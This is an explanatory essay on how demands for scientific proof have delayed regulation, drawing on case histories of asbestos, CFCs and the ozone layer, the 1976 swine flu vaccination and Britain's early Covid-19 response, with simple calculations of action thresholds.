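Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008), in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, argue that the tactic is much more widespread. Most scientific findings are matters of probability, so if an agency can't regulate anything until the science is unambiguous, companies can defeat or postpone most regulation, often for decades. They describe their study as exploratory, and it draws on controversies that other researchers had already documented. It shows that the tactic recurs, but not what share of demands for certainty are tactical.

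Arguments for delay usually start from a real weakness in the evidence. Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing Scientific Uncertainty* explains that scientists can't deliberately expose people to a suspected poison, so they study animals or people who have already been exposed. Honest scientists will admit that results in animals may not apply to humans, and that exposed people may differ from everyone else in other ways.

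A critic can then take the studies one at a time. Suppose a chemical has a 20% chance of being harmful, and that a study will link it to disease 80% of the time if it is harmful and 20% of the time if it isn't. After one study finds a link, the chance of harm is 50%. After five such results from independent studies, it is 99.6%. The critic can truthfully say that each study alone leaves the question open, and a listener may conclude that all five together do too. A good objection would be that all five studies share a flaw, such as failing to allow for smoking, in which case they may be worth little more than one.

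Critics describe the studies as flawed or incomplete and conclude from this that regulation would be premature, an argument that Nieman Reports associates with the phrase "junk science". That conclusion depends on how strong the evidence must be to justify acting, a threshold the critics seldom state.

Finally, the company calls for more research and keeps selling the product while the research goes on. The results have gaps too, so the company can repeat the argument. Unlike the public, the company gains from waiting even if nobody learns anything. If it earns £50 million a year from the product, a campaign that delays a ban by a year is profitable if it costs less than that.

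People can manufacture doubt for political reasons as well as for money. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that a small group of scientists who opposed government regulation had cast doubt on one environmental problem after another. One was acid rain, which forms when pollution from burning fuel mixes with water in the air. Two of these scientists, William Nierenberg and Fred Singer, contributed to an official US report in 1984 and argued that the research didn't yet justify government action, according to LitCharts' *Certainty, Doubt, and the Scientific Method*. Congress didn't pass a law against acid rain until 1990. In 2007, an institute connected with Nierenberg still maintained that scientists hadn't studied acid rain enough to understand it.

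Oreskes and Conway contrast this with the pesticide DDT, which the US government banned in 1972 on substantial evidence, without waiting for everyone to be certain. Their account is a political example of Campbell and Kay's finding, since people who disliked regulation were arguing that there was nothing to regulate. It doesn't show that Nierenberg and Singer knew they were wrong. They may have sincerely demanded stronger evidence than they would have for a conclusion they liked.

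### When the interested party is right

A company can gain from delay and still be right about the evidence. In the 1980 benzene case, the oil industry fought a stricter limit that would have cost it money, and it won in the Supreme Court. The workplace safety agency then estimated the risk, and in 1987 it imposed the limit it had originally wanted, one part per million. The delay may well have harmed workers, but the industry had objected to a real gap in the agency's case.

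The sociologist Robert Merton's norms of science included judging a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes it, as MacCoun (1998) recounts. That is right for an argument we can check ourselves. If a company's scientist says that a study did not account for smoking, we can read the study, and the scientist's salary is irrelevant. The salary matters when we have to take the scientist's word for something, such as unpublished test results that only the company has seen.

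Accusations of bad faith are also easy to make. *Controversy Over Uncertainty* (2010) criticizes a scholar for supporting the term "manufactured controversy" by citing an essay in which the term never appears. Opponents could make the same accusation against campaigners, regulators and researchers, who have an interest in donations, budgets and grants. Makers of asbestos and of ozone-destroying chemicals also asked for more proof, and critics now compare AI companies with tobacco companies, but neither fact answers a specific question about the data.

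### Tests for a selective demand

A demand for proof is usually easier to examine than the motives of the person making it. The most useful question is what evidence would be enough, which Clive Jenkins asked the British health department in 1983. In 1972, Panzer described research as the tobacco industry's way of settling whether smoking was harmful, eight years after the Surgeon General had concluded that it caused lung cancer. People who want a ban should also be able to say what result would persuade them that the product was safe enough.

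We can also ask whether the speaker would accept the same evidence for the opposite conclusion. It is reasonable to want stronger evidence for a ban that would close a factory than for a warning label, but the quality of a study doesn't depend on its result. If a company dismisses a study that found tumours in rats because rats aren't people, it can't then rely on a similar study that found none.

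According to the historian Robert Proctor, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), when smokers later sued the tobacco industry, its new position was that "everyone knew but no one had proof", so smokers had only themselves to blame. The industry was treating the same evidence as too weak to require companies to act but strong enough to make smokers responsible for their own cancers.

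People sometimes demand evidence that can't exist until the harm has happened. Someone who wants to see human cases of a slow-developing cancer could instead name an earlier sign they would accept, such as tumours in animals or damage in the blood cells of exposed workers, and say what restriction should follow if it appears. If they reject every early sign, their standard can't be met until people have been harmed.

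## What do asbestos and the ozone layer show about waiting for proof?

British officials waited three decades for proof that asbestos dust was harmful, and by the time they had it, many workers had breathed in enough to kill them. By contrast, governments agreed to cut ozone-destroying chemicals before anyone had shown that the chemicals were causing ozone loss in the atmosphere. But a demand for proof explains only part of the difference, because Britain did not ban asbestos until more than 30 years after most experts agreed that it caused cancer.

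### Asbestos in Britain

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist fire and acid and can be spun into cloth. Companies began mining white asbestos in Canada in 1879. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, start their history of its dangers with Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. In 1898 she listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were plainly harming people's lungs. A government doctor had looked at the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles.

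Deane also explained that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive in it, so the only convincing proof would be "reliable comparative statistics of mortality". Inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them.

In 1906, the physician Montague Murray told a government committee about a patient who had died after 14 years in an asbestos factory. The man had said that ten people worked in the carding room when he started, and that he was the only one still alive. Murray had only the man's word for this. If each of the other nine had a one in five chance of dying from an unrelated cause in those years, the chance of all nine dying by coincidence was about one in two million. Tuberculosis might have spread through the room, or the man might have been wrong. Nobody checked, although anyone with the nine names could have started to.

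Murray also told the committee he had heard that factories were taking much more trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely in future. The committee left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. In the same year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles.

One British factory inspector later said that experiments on rats in 1911 had given reasonable grounds for suspecting asbestos dust, and inspectors pressed factories to install extractor fans in the dustiest processes. Further inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify doing more. *Too little, too late?* (Bartrip, 1998) reports that the 1917 inquiry concluded that "no further evidence incriminating asbestos had come to light", and that the inspectorate never published the results.

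By 1918, insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the work was harmful. The insurers may have known no more than the British inspectors, but they could act on a suspicion, because an insurer who wrongly turns away a customer loses only a small profit. An inspector needed a stronger case to impose new costs on a whole industry, though a suspicion was enough to justify a survey of its workers.

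That survey finally began in 1928, after a doctor in Glasgow reported an asbestos worker with scarred lungs. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, examined 363 workers and published the results with the engineer Charles Price in 1930. He found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that can be fatal, in about a quarter of them, including 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years and none of those who had done so for less than four. Gee and Greenberg point out that these figures were probably too low, since Merewether examined only people still well enough to work. The government responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust.

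### From asbestosis to cancer

The 1931 rules were meant to prevent asbestosis, but doctors soon began to report lung cancer in asbestos workers too. German officials accepted the link in 1938 and made the cancer eligible for compensation in 1943. In Britain, the manufacturer Turner Brothers looked three times for extra cancer deaths among its Rochdale workers and found none, although the company doctor who worked on this admitted he knew nothing about statistics.

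In 1953 the company brought in Richard Doll, an epidemiologist who was also studying smoking. Doll found that people who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Turner's directors tried to suppress the result, but he published it in 1955. The British government took another 30 years to compensate workers for lung cancer caused by asbestos, and then only if they had asbestosis as well.

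In 1960, J. C. Wagner and his colleagues in South Africa reported that of 47 people with mesothelioma, a normally very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, 45 had been around asbestos. Some had never worked with it and had only played on waste dumps as children. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough to cause mesothelioma, whereas asbestosis and lung cancer usually took ten years or more. By 1964, after further studies in London and New York, most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

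In 1969, Britain set a limit on asbestos dust without taking either cancer into account. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at that limit. The government tightened the limits in the 1980s, after a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had worked in an asbestos factory for a few months and was dying of mesothelioma at 47. It banned all asbestos in 1998, and the ban took effect the next year.

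A lack of proof can't explain this last delay. By the 1960s, the argument was mostly about whether people could use asbestos safely and what they would lose by giving it up. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* called a complete ban "ludicrous", on the grounds that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. Asbestos did have benefits. Car makers used it in brakes, and someone had estimated in 1919 that it could have prevented 95% of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s.

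But *The Lancet* offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable. Many American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s. Gee and Greenberg blame the slow spread of substitutes partly on industry cartels and partly on the price of asbestos, which was low because buyers didn't pay for the illnesses it caused.

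Similar arguments delayed a ban in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991. The judges ruled that the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate, though they did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous. In March 2024 the EPA banned white asbestos, the only kind that American companies still used, but gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to stop using it. Both companies and campaigners challenged the rule in court.

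Dozens of countries have banned asbestos, but mines in Russia, Kazakhstan and China were still producing it in large quantities in the early 2020s. Canada challenged France's ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. In their 2001 ruling, the appeal judges rejected two common demands for certainty. They held that a government protecting health doesn't have to put a number on the risk, and may rely on qualified and respected scientists even if they are in the minority.

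### Why did the proof come so late?

When a harm takes decades to appear, many people have already been exposed by the time there is proof. Suppose 1,000 new people breathe a dangerous dust every year, and 5% of them die from it exactly 40 years later. Nobody dies for the first 40 years, and after that 50 people die each year. If the government bans the dust after five years of deaths, 250 people have died. But 45,000 people have breathed the dust by then, and 2,250 of them will die from it, including 2,000 who die after the ban.

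If the same dust killed people after two years, a government that also waited for five years of deaths would act in year seven, and 350 people would die in total. Both governments ask for the same evidence and react to it equally fast, but the longer delay between exposure and death leads to 1,900 more deaths.

Mesothelioma appeared on average 40 years after someone first breathed asbestos, and lung cancer after 20 to 25 years. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims whom the Dutch government expected between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace commissioned the study, so the figure may be too high. Even on this estimate, a 1965 ban, introduced as soon as experts accepted the mesothelioma evidence, would have come too late for more than a third of the victims.

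Working conditions also changed faster than the evidence arrived. In 1955 Doll could measure the risk for people who had started work in the dusty factories of the 1920s and early 1930s. He could say much less about those who had started after the 1931 rules, because few of them had worked long enough to develop lung cancer. By the time they had, the dust levels had changed again, and a manufacturer could again blame the bad results on past conditions. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". Murray's remark about improved factories in 1906 was an early example.

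In 1964 researchers who had studied workers from the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory suggested that the special dangers of the job might have been completely eliminated. Some of the improvement may have been real. But in Irving Selikoff's study of New York insulation workers, a clear excess of lung cancer appeared only after he had followed them for 25 years. A shorter study can easily find no excess even if the danger remains.

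When Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers took comfort in pointing out the retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party after 20 or 30 years in the job, but those who had died weren't there to be seen. Deane had warned about exactly this problem in 1898.

Anyone facing a slow harm therefore has to look for earlier signs of it. For asbestosis, inspectors could have compared the lungs and death rates of long-serving workers with those of new ones, as Merewether eventually did. Gee and Greenberg think such surveys were possible soon after the first warnings. Mesothelioma would have been much harder to foresee, but if the government had cut dust levels earlier to prevent asbestosis, it would also have prevented some of the cancers.

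### Is this only hindsight?

Bartrip argues that histories like this one make scattered remarks look like a clear warning by putting them together. The chief woman inspector's report for 1899 discussed asbestos in fewer than six lines of a 536-page volume. An 891-page book on dangerous trades, published in 1902, mentioned it once. The leading textbooks didn't cover it, and as late as 1929 a chest specialist said he couldn't find it in any standard work on lung disease.

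This had ordinary causes. The industry employed only 3,762 people in 1921. The disease developed slowly and looked like tuberculosis, inspectors lost track of sick workers who left, and researchers who studied dust were mostly interested in silica. Several other hazards seemed to be killing more people. After doctors described clear cases in the 1920s, the inspectorate moved quickly, and the new rules came less than four years after Merewether's inquiry began.

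The trade unions accepted those rules too. Their medical adviser, Thomas Legge, thought the rules might make asbestosis almost disappear. He had resigned as a government inspector because Britain would not ban lead paint. Inspectors and manufacturers had agreed to treat the dust level in one kind of spinning as acceptable because Merewether had found little disease among spinners. Bartrip sees no reason to doubt that they believed the level was acceptable, although they were wrong.

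He argues persuasively that the case for strict regulation was weak before the 1920s. But officials in 1906 could have investigated without regulating the industry. They could have checked whether nine people from one room had died, or followed up the French report. Deane had already named the statistics that would help. Even without hindsight, a cheap inquiry into a possibly fatal hazard was worthwhile. The inspectors of 1917 could hardly expect new evidence to "come to light" when nobody was surveying the workers.

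The inspectors had many other trades to worry about, and surveying each would have been expensive, but Deane's list for 1898 contained only four dusty occupations. In a book published in 1934, Legge wrote that "opportunities for discovery and prevention were badly missed". He added that he was looking back with present knowledge, so Bartrip doesn't count this as an admission of neglect. But Legge had spent 28 years as a medical inspector, and he wrote long before the critics of the late twentieth century.

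Bartrip's defence of the 1931 rules is weaker. He notes that recorded asbestosis deaths doubled between 1931 and 1957 while asbestos imports rose sevenfold, so deaths fell relative to the size of the industry. But people who died in 1957 had typically started breathing the dust many years earlier, when imports were much lower, so comparing their deaths with 1957 imports makes the rules look more effective than they were. Doll's finding that the disease became rarer among men who had spent fewer years in the old conditions is better evidence that the rules helped. They might have helped more if inspectors had enforced them, but there were only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

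### Ozone: a theory without a measured loss

Ozone is a form of oxygen that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres up, according to IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy some of the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and spray cans because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and hardly react with anything.

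That stability was the problem, because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), and a second reaction sets the chlorine free again:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reactions leave the chlorine unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland predicted that ozone would fall by 7% to 13% over the next century, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992). Nobody had measured any such loss. Scientists knew from laboratory work that the reactions occurred, and from air samples that CFCs were accumulating.

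The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. This was better than a flat refusal, but the company didn't say how much ozone loss would count or who would judge the evidence.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada and a few Nordic countries took similar steps. The switch cost little because other propellants and simple pumps worked well enough. Most countries did nothing, and the countries with bans kept using CFCs in refrigerators and foams.

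Over the next few years, the scientific case seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 7% in 1976 and more than 16% in 1979, but only 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. Reason reports that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might rise by 1%. The forecasts changed as chemists measured reaction rates more accurately and added other gases to their models. By 1984, DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes.

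It was reasonable to worry less as the estimates fell, but not to treat the latest figure as settled. The estimates had gone from 7% to 16% and then down to 3% in eight years, so they were unreliable and could have been wrong in either direction. The models all left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds, which turned out to be the most important factor over Antarctica.

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a large seasonal loss of ozone above their research station at Halley Bay. By October 1984, ozone there had fallen by between a third and a half. No model had predicted anything like it. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software flagged them as possible errors. The British team noticed the change partly because people had been taking the same measurement at Halley Bay since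 1957.

### What did governments know at Montreal?

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They had good evidence that CFCs released chlorine in the stratosphere and that chlorine destroyed ozone, and nobody doubted that the Antarctic hole was real. But they had no proof that CFCs had caused the hole. Some scientists blamed changes in the wind, and others blamed the sun. No one had firmly established that ozone had declined over the places where most people live, or shown that anyone had been harmed.

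The negotiators left the ozone hole out of their calculations because they couldn't explain it. They relied mainly on models of what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Judge Wilkey had wanted proof that leaded petrol had already caused harm before the US government restricted it, so he would presumably have found this evidence inadequate.

Researchers announced the causal evidence on 30 September 1987, two weeks after the signing. NASA had flown research aircraft from Chile into the hole in August and September, and the instruments showed that chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the first reaction above, rose sharply just where ozone fell. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also fallen over much of the northern hemisphere, by 1.7% to 3% since 1969.

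Early that month, three US senators had reminded DuPont of its promise. Its chairman replied that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after the panel's report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The company kept its word, nearly 14 years after Molina and Rowland's paper. By the time the evidence met its original standard, much of the damage was done, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

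### A treaty that governments could tighten

Cutting CFCs by half would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept building up. The Montreal Protocol worked because governments expected to revise it. They had agreed to review the controls at least every four years from 1990, using new assessments by scientists, engineers and economists. They could also speed up the cuts for any chemical already listed without ratifying a new treaty each time, if necessary by a two-thirds vote that bound every member.

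European ministers accepted in March 1989 that CFCs had to be phased out completely. The treaty's members agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for richer countries. The first cuts had been a precaution, but by this stage governments were acting on strong evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone.

Britain's 1931 asbestos rules had no schedule for review. Nobody was required to reconsider them after Doll's results in 1955 or Wagner's in 1960, and they stayed largely the same until 1969. Regular reviews would have required ministers to decide whether to change the rules, but would not have guaranteed a better decision.

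Reviews also help when the replacements cause problems. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to cut HFCs too in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) reports that the 2022 scientific assessment estimated these cuts would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Some artificial fibres that could replace asbestos also turned out to be carcinogenic, as British safety officials had predicted in 1979. Mineral wool and glass fibre, though, seem much less dangerous than asbestos.

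If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 assessment, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. They are no longer the newest official estimates, because the executive summary of the next assessment is already out and the full report is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) warn that leaks of ozone-destroying chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

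Even now, a single year's observations can't prove much. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres. NOAA (2026), the American agency that helps monitor the hole, attributes its size to unusual weather and says recovery is still on track. A NASA scientist estimated that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if atmospheric levels of ozone-destroying chemicals were still as high as in 2000.

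### Why was ozone easier?

| | Asbestos | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before harm | 10 to 40 years from first exposure to disease | Decades, since CFCs persist and skin cancer develops slowly |
| Earlier sign of damage | Scarred lungs in long-serving workers, but little warning of mesothelioma | Falling ozone, which instruments could measure |
| Substitutes | Available for most uses by the 1970s | Easy for spray cans, still in development for other uses in 1987 |
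| Producers | Mines and manufacturers in many countries | A few chemical companies, with DuPont making about a quarter of the world's supply |
| Who was at risk | Mostly workers and their neighbours | Everyone |

The harm from CFCs was at least as slow as the harm from asbestos, so delay alone can't explain why governments treated them differently. In 2001 the European Environment Agency described the damage from both as unstoppable once it was on the way, and expected thousands of extra skin cancers from ozone loss over the next 50 years. But scientists could measure ozone directly, without waiting for the cancers. Newspapers could also print a satellite map of the ozone hole, which probably alarmed the public more than any forecast did.

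The small number of producers made a treaty easier to negotiate and enforce. It also mattered that DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. A chemical company with new refrigerants can profit from a ban on the old ones, especially if the ban also applies to its competitors, whereas an asbestos mine's owner gains nothing when customers switch to mineral wool.

Sunstein, who objected to strong precautionary rules because there are risks on both sides, gives a simpler explanation. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he argued that the United States supported the ozone treaty because the expected benefits to the country far exceeded the costs. The EPA had estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. For the Kyoto Protocol,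 the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, he cited an estimate of $325 billion in costs to the United States and only $12 billion in benefits.

If the ozone estimates are right, the action threshold was 21 divided by 3,575, or about 0.6%, so the treaty was worth signing even if there was only a 1% chance that Molina and Rowland were right. If the EPA exaggerated the benefits tenfold, which is possible because it counted deaths more than a century ahead, the threshold would still be only 6%, and few scientists in 1987 would have put the probability that low. Kyoto's estimated benefits were smaller than its costs even if the science was certain, so better proof of climate change alone would not have changed the American decision.

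This is a good explanation of why the American government didn't need proof in 1987. The demand for proof still matters, though, because someone who refuses to act on an unproved theory will ignore a bargain like this however good it is. The costs also depended on regulation. DuPont said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Similarly, stricter asbestos rules would have raised the price of asbestos and encouraged other companies to develop replacements sooner. Precautions may not become cheap until a government requires them.

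There is no comparable calculation for asbestos. Gee and Greenberg value the 400,000 cancer deaths expected in Europe at €400 billion, or €1 million each, but they don't estimate what an earlier ban would have cost. Their figures show that the harm was enormous, but not in which year a ban became worthwhile.

Luck also helped with ozone. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, wrote that the world had been heading for a dead end and had escaped by "good fortune rather than good judgement". Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If manufacturers had chosen bromine compounds in the 1930s, the damage could have been worldwide and severe before anyone knew how to look for it.

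### Two warnings that we know were right

People still tell both histories because the warnings turned out to be correct. Readers already know that Deane was right about the dust, but the officials of 1898 did not, and they had many other reports that might have been equally alarming.

In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston warned that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic airliners could destroy a large part of the ozone layer. By the late 1970s, after new measurements of the reactions, modellers expected the aircraft to cause little ozone loss or even a slight gain, although later research revived some of the concern. Waiting for the chemistry to settle before acting would have been bad advice about CFCs, though someone who studied only the airliner episode might recommend it.

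The European Environment Agency accepts that nobody could have foreseen some of the harmful consequences in its case studies. A later review of 88 alleged false alarms is a better guide to how often early warnings prove correct than the agency's collection of missed warnings. This proportion matters because a precaution worth taking if one in 20 warnings as good as Deane's is right may be far too expensive if only one in 1,000 is.

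A historian could partly answer the question by finding out what happened to the workers exposed to each hazard in the factory inspectors' reports for 1898, including workers in the other three dusty trades on Deane's list.

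## What do pandemics show about acting too late and too early?

In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an influenza pandemic that never came. In early 2020 the British government was slow to act against Covid-19, and a public inquiry concluded that the delay cost thousands of lives. In both cases officials had little data and little time to collect more, because an infection can spread through a country in weeks.

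### The swine flu programme

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill with influenza, and one died after an overnight hike. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, found swine flu in the dead man and three others. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 had no specific immunity to it. Antibody tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught swine flu. Doctors searched elsewhere in New Jersey, at other camps and abroad, but found no other cases that had spread from person to person.

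The CDC's advisers met on 10 March. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reports that most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody argued over these figures at the meeting. Few expected the virus to be as severe as the one in 1918. Someone who thought a pandemic had a 2% chance of happening, and a 2% chance of being that severe if it did, would put the risk of another 1918 at one in 2,500.

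Those odds disappeared from the discussion within five days. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memorandum warning of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March David Mathews, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, asked how probable it was, and an official answered "Unknown". Later that morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He had apparently doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled since then.

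Mathews later explained that "unknown" had to mean a probability above zero, which was reason enough to act if there was time. He thought no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the government had done nothing because the risk was only 2% or 5%. He may have been right about the voters, but treating the lack of a probability as a reason to vaccinate the whole country looks like probability neglect. British officials in 1983 did the opposite with AIDS, using the lack of proof as a reason to wait.

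On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked a room of scientists and health officials whether anyone objected. Nobody spoke, though one of the experts later regretted staying silent. Russell Alexander, the adviser who had argued most for a pause, had not been invited. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for every American.

The programme nearly collapsed that summer because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. Congress took on the liability in August, after a deadly outbreak in Pennsylvania, later identified as Legionnaires' disease, looked for a few days as if it might be swine flu. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after their injections at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. Laboratory tests cleared the vaccine. The CDC estimated that 10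 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die shortly after an injection.

A real side effect appeared in November, when doctors in several states reported vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Early figures suggested that vaccination made the syndrome 11 times more likely, with a risk of about one in 105,000 of developing it and one in 2 million of dying from it. At those rates, 40 million vaccinations would lead to about 380 cases and 20 deaths. That autumn, doctors found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

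### Was Ford's decision wrong, or only unlucky?

A precaution can be right even if the danger never arrives. The decision in March 1976 should be judged by whether the chance of a pandemic, as it looked then, was above the action threshold.

According to Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, of the two previous pandemics, the one in 1957 killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion, and the one in 1968 killed about 33,000 and cost $3.9 billion. If a $135 million programme could have halved such losses, its action threshold was about 4% for a pandemic like that of 1957 and 7% for one like that of 1968. Both figures are within the range the advisers had in mind.

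The threshold is much lower if we count only lives. Suppose officials had known about Guillain-Barré syndrome and expected vaccinating 200 million people to cause 100 deaths. If vaccination prevented half of the 33,000 deaths in a pandemic, it would on average prevent more deaths than it caused as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.6%.

So it was reasonable to prepare, but the government never properly compared vaccinating everyone with making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Manufacturers grow influenza vaccine in eggs and needed an order within two weeks, but the government could wait until the summer to decide about injections. At the March meeting, Alexander had asked what evidence would make the CDC stop and stockpile the vaccine, but according to a reporter who was there, nobody answered him.

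Sencer's staff had a serious argument against stockpiling. Immunity takes two weeks to develop after an injection, and meanwhile air passengers could carry the virus across the country. The faster the virus spreads, the stronger this argument is. Suppose doctors notice a second outbreak when there are 100 new cases a week, and vaccinating everyone takes eight weeks, roughly what some sceptics later claimed they could have managed. If cases double every week, there will be about 26,000 a week by the end. If they double twice a week, there will be about 6.5 million, and much of the vaccine will have come too late.

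By July nobody had found a new case for months, even in the southern hemisphere, where it was winter. When Ford asked whether anything had changed, Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a probability that is "unknown" can't fall. Someone who had first put the probability at 10%, and thought a real pandemic had a 70% chance of being detected by July, would by then have lowered the estimate to about 3%, below both of the thresholds based on money.

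Ford was right to order the vaccine, but even given what was known in March, he was wrong to commit the government to vaccinating everyone without saying what would change the plan. Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred a smaller response, or a trigger for mass vaccination that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

### What did Britain know in early 2020?

British officials had much stronger evidence of a threat in 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Sounding the Alarm* (2023) records that on 7 January an Edinburgh scientist received a report from the Wuhan health authorities listing 59 suspected cases of a new respiratory disease, seven of them critical. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry (2023) that the report seemed to him to contain evidence that a pandemic was under way. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 10 January,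 according to *Understanding the pathogen*, part of an official British technical report. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January.

In *Module 2 Report*, the inquiry's chair, Hallett, calls February 2020 "a lost month". By the end of January scientists knew that the virus had spread beyond China, and that it was making many more people there seriously ill than the official figures showed. Ministers knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch it.

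Officials mainly lacked a reliable count of infections in Britain. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* explains that they were testing too few people to get one. A low number of confirmed cases was therefore weak evidence that the virus was rare. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of infections was several times higher than earlier estimates. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and isolate, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home.

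The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown order should have come a week earlier. Using modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, it estimated that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of the total. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. They have a point, because nobody can observe what an earlier lockdown would have done, and any model depends on assumptions about how people would otherwise have behaved. The true figure could be thousands higher or lower. But infections were rising quickly, so it is hard to believe that an earlier lockdown would have made no difference to deaths that spring.

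Starting the milder measures earlier might have helped even more. Hallett argues that if the advice of 16 March had come sooner, there would at least have been time to see whether it was working, and the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. A modest precaution would have given ministers better evidence before they had to consider a drastic one. The lockdown also did a lot of harm, including delaying the diagnosis of other diseases and disrupting children's education, and none of the UK's four governments had looked closely enough at these harms beforehand.

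By autumn 2020 the UK's governments had better data, and scientists had been predicting a second wave since early in the pandemic, so a lack of evidence can't explain why ministers chose restrictions for England that were too weak to control the virus. They had to impose another lockdown on 5 November. In late 2021 the governments relied largely on vaccines against the Omicron variant. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. Omicron was milder, but that doesn't show that the governments had prepared properly for a worse variant.

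### What does a week of waiting cost?

Suppose infections double every three and a half days, so they quadruple every week. A country with 1,000 new infections a day will have 4,000 a day after one week, 16,000 after two and 64,000 after three.

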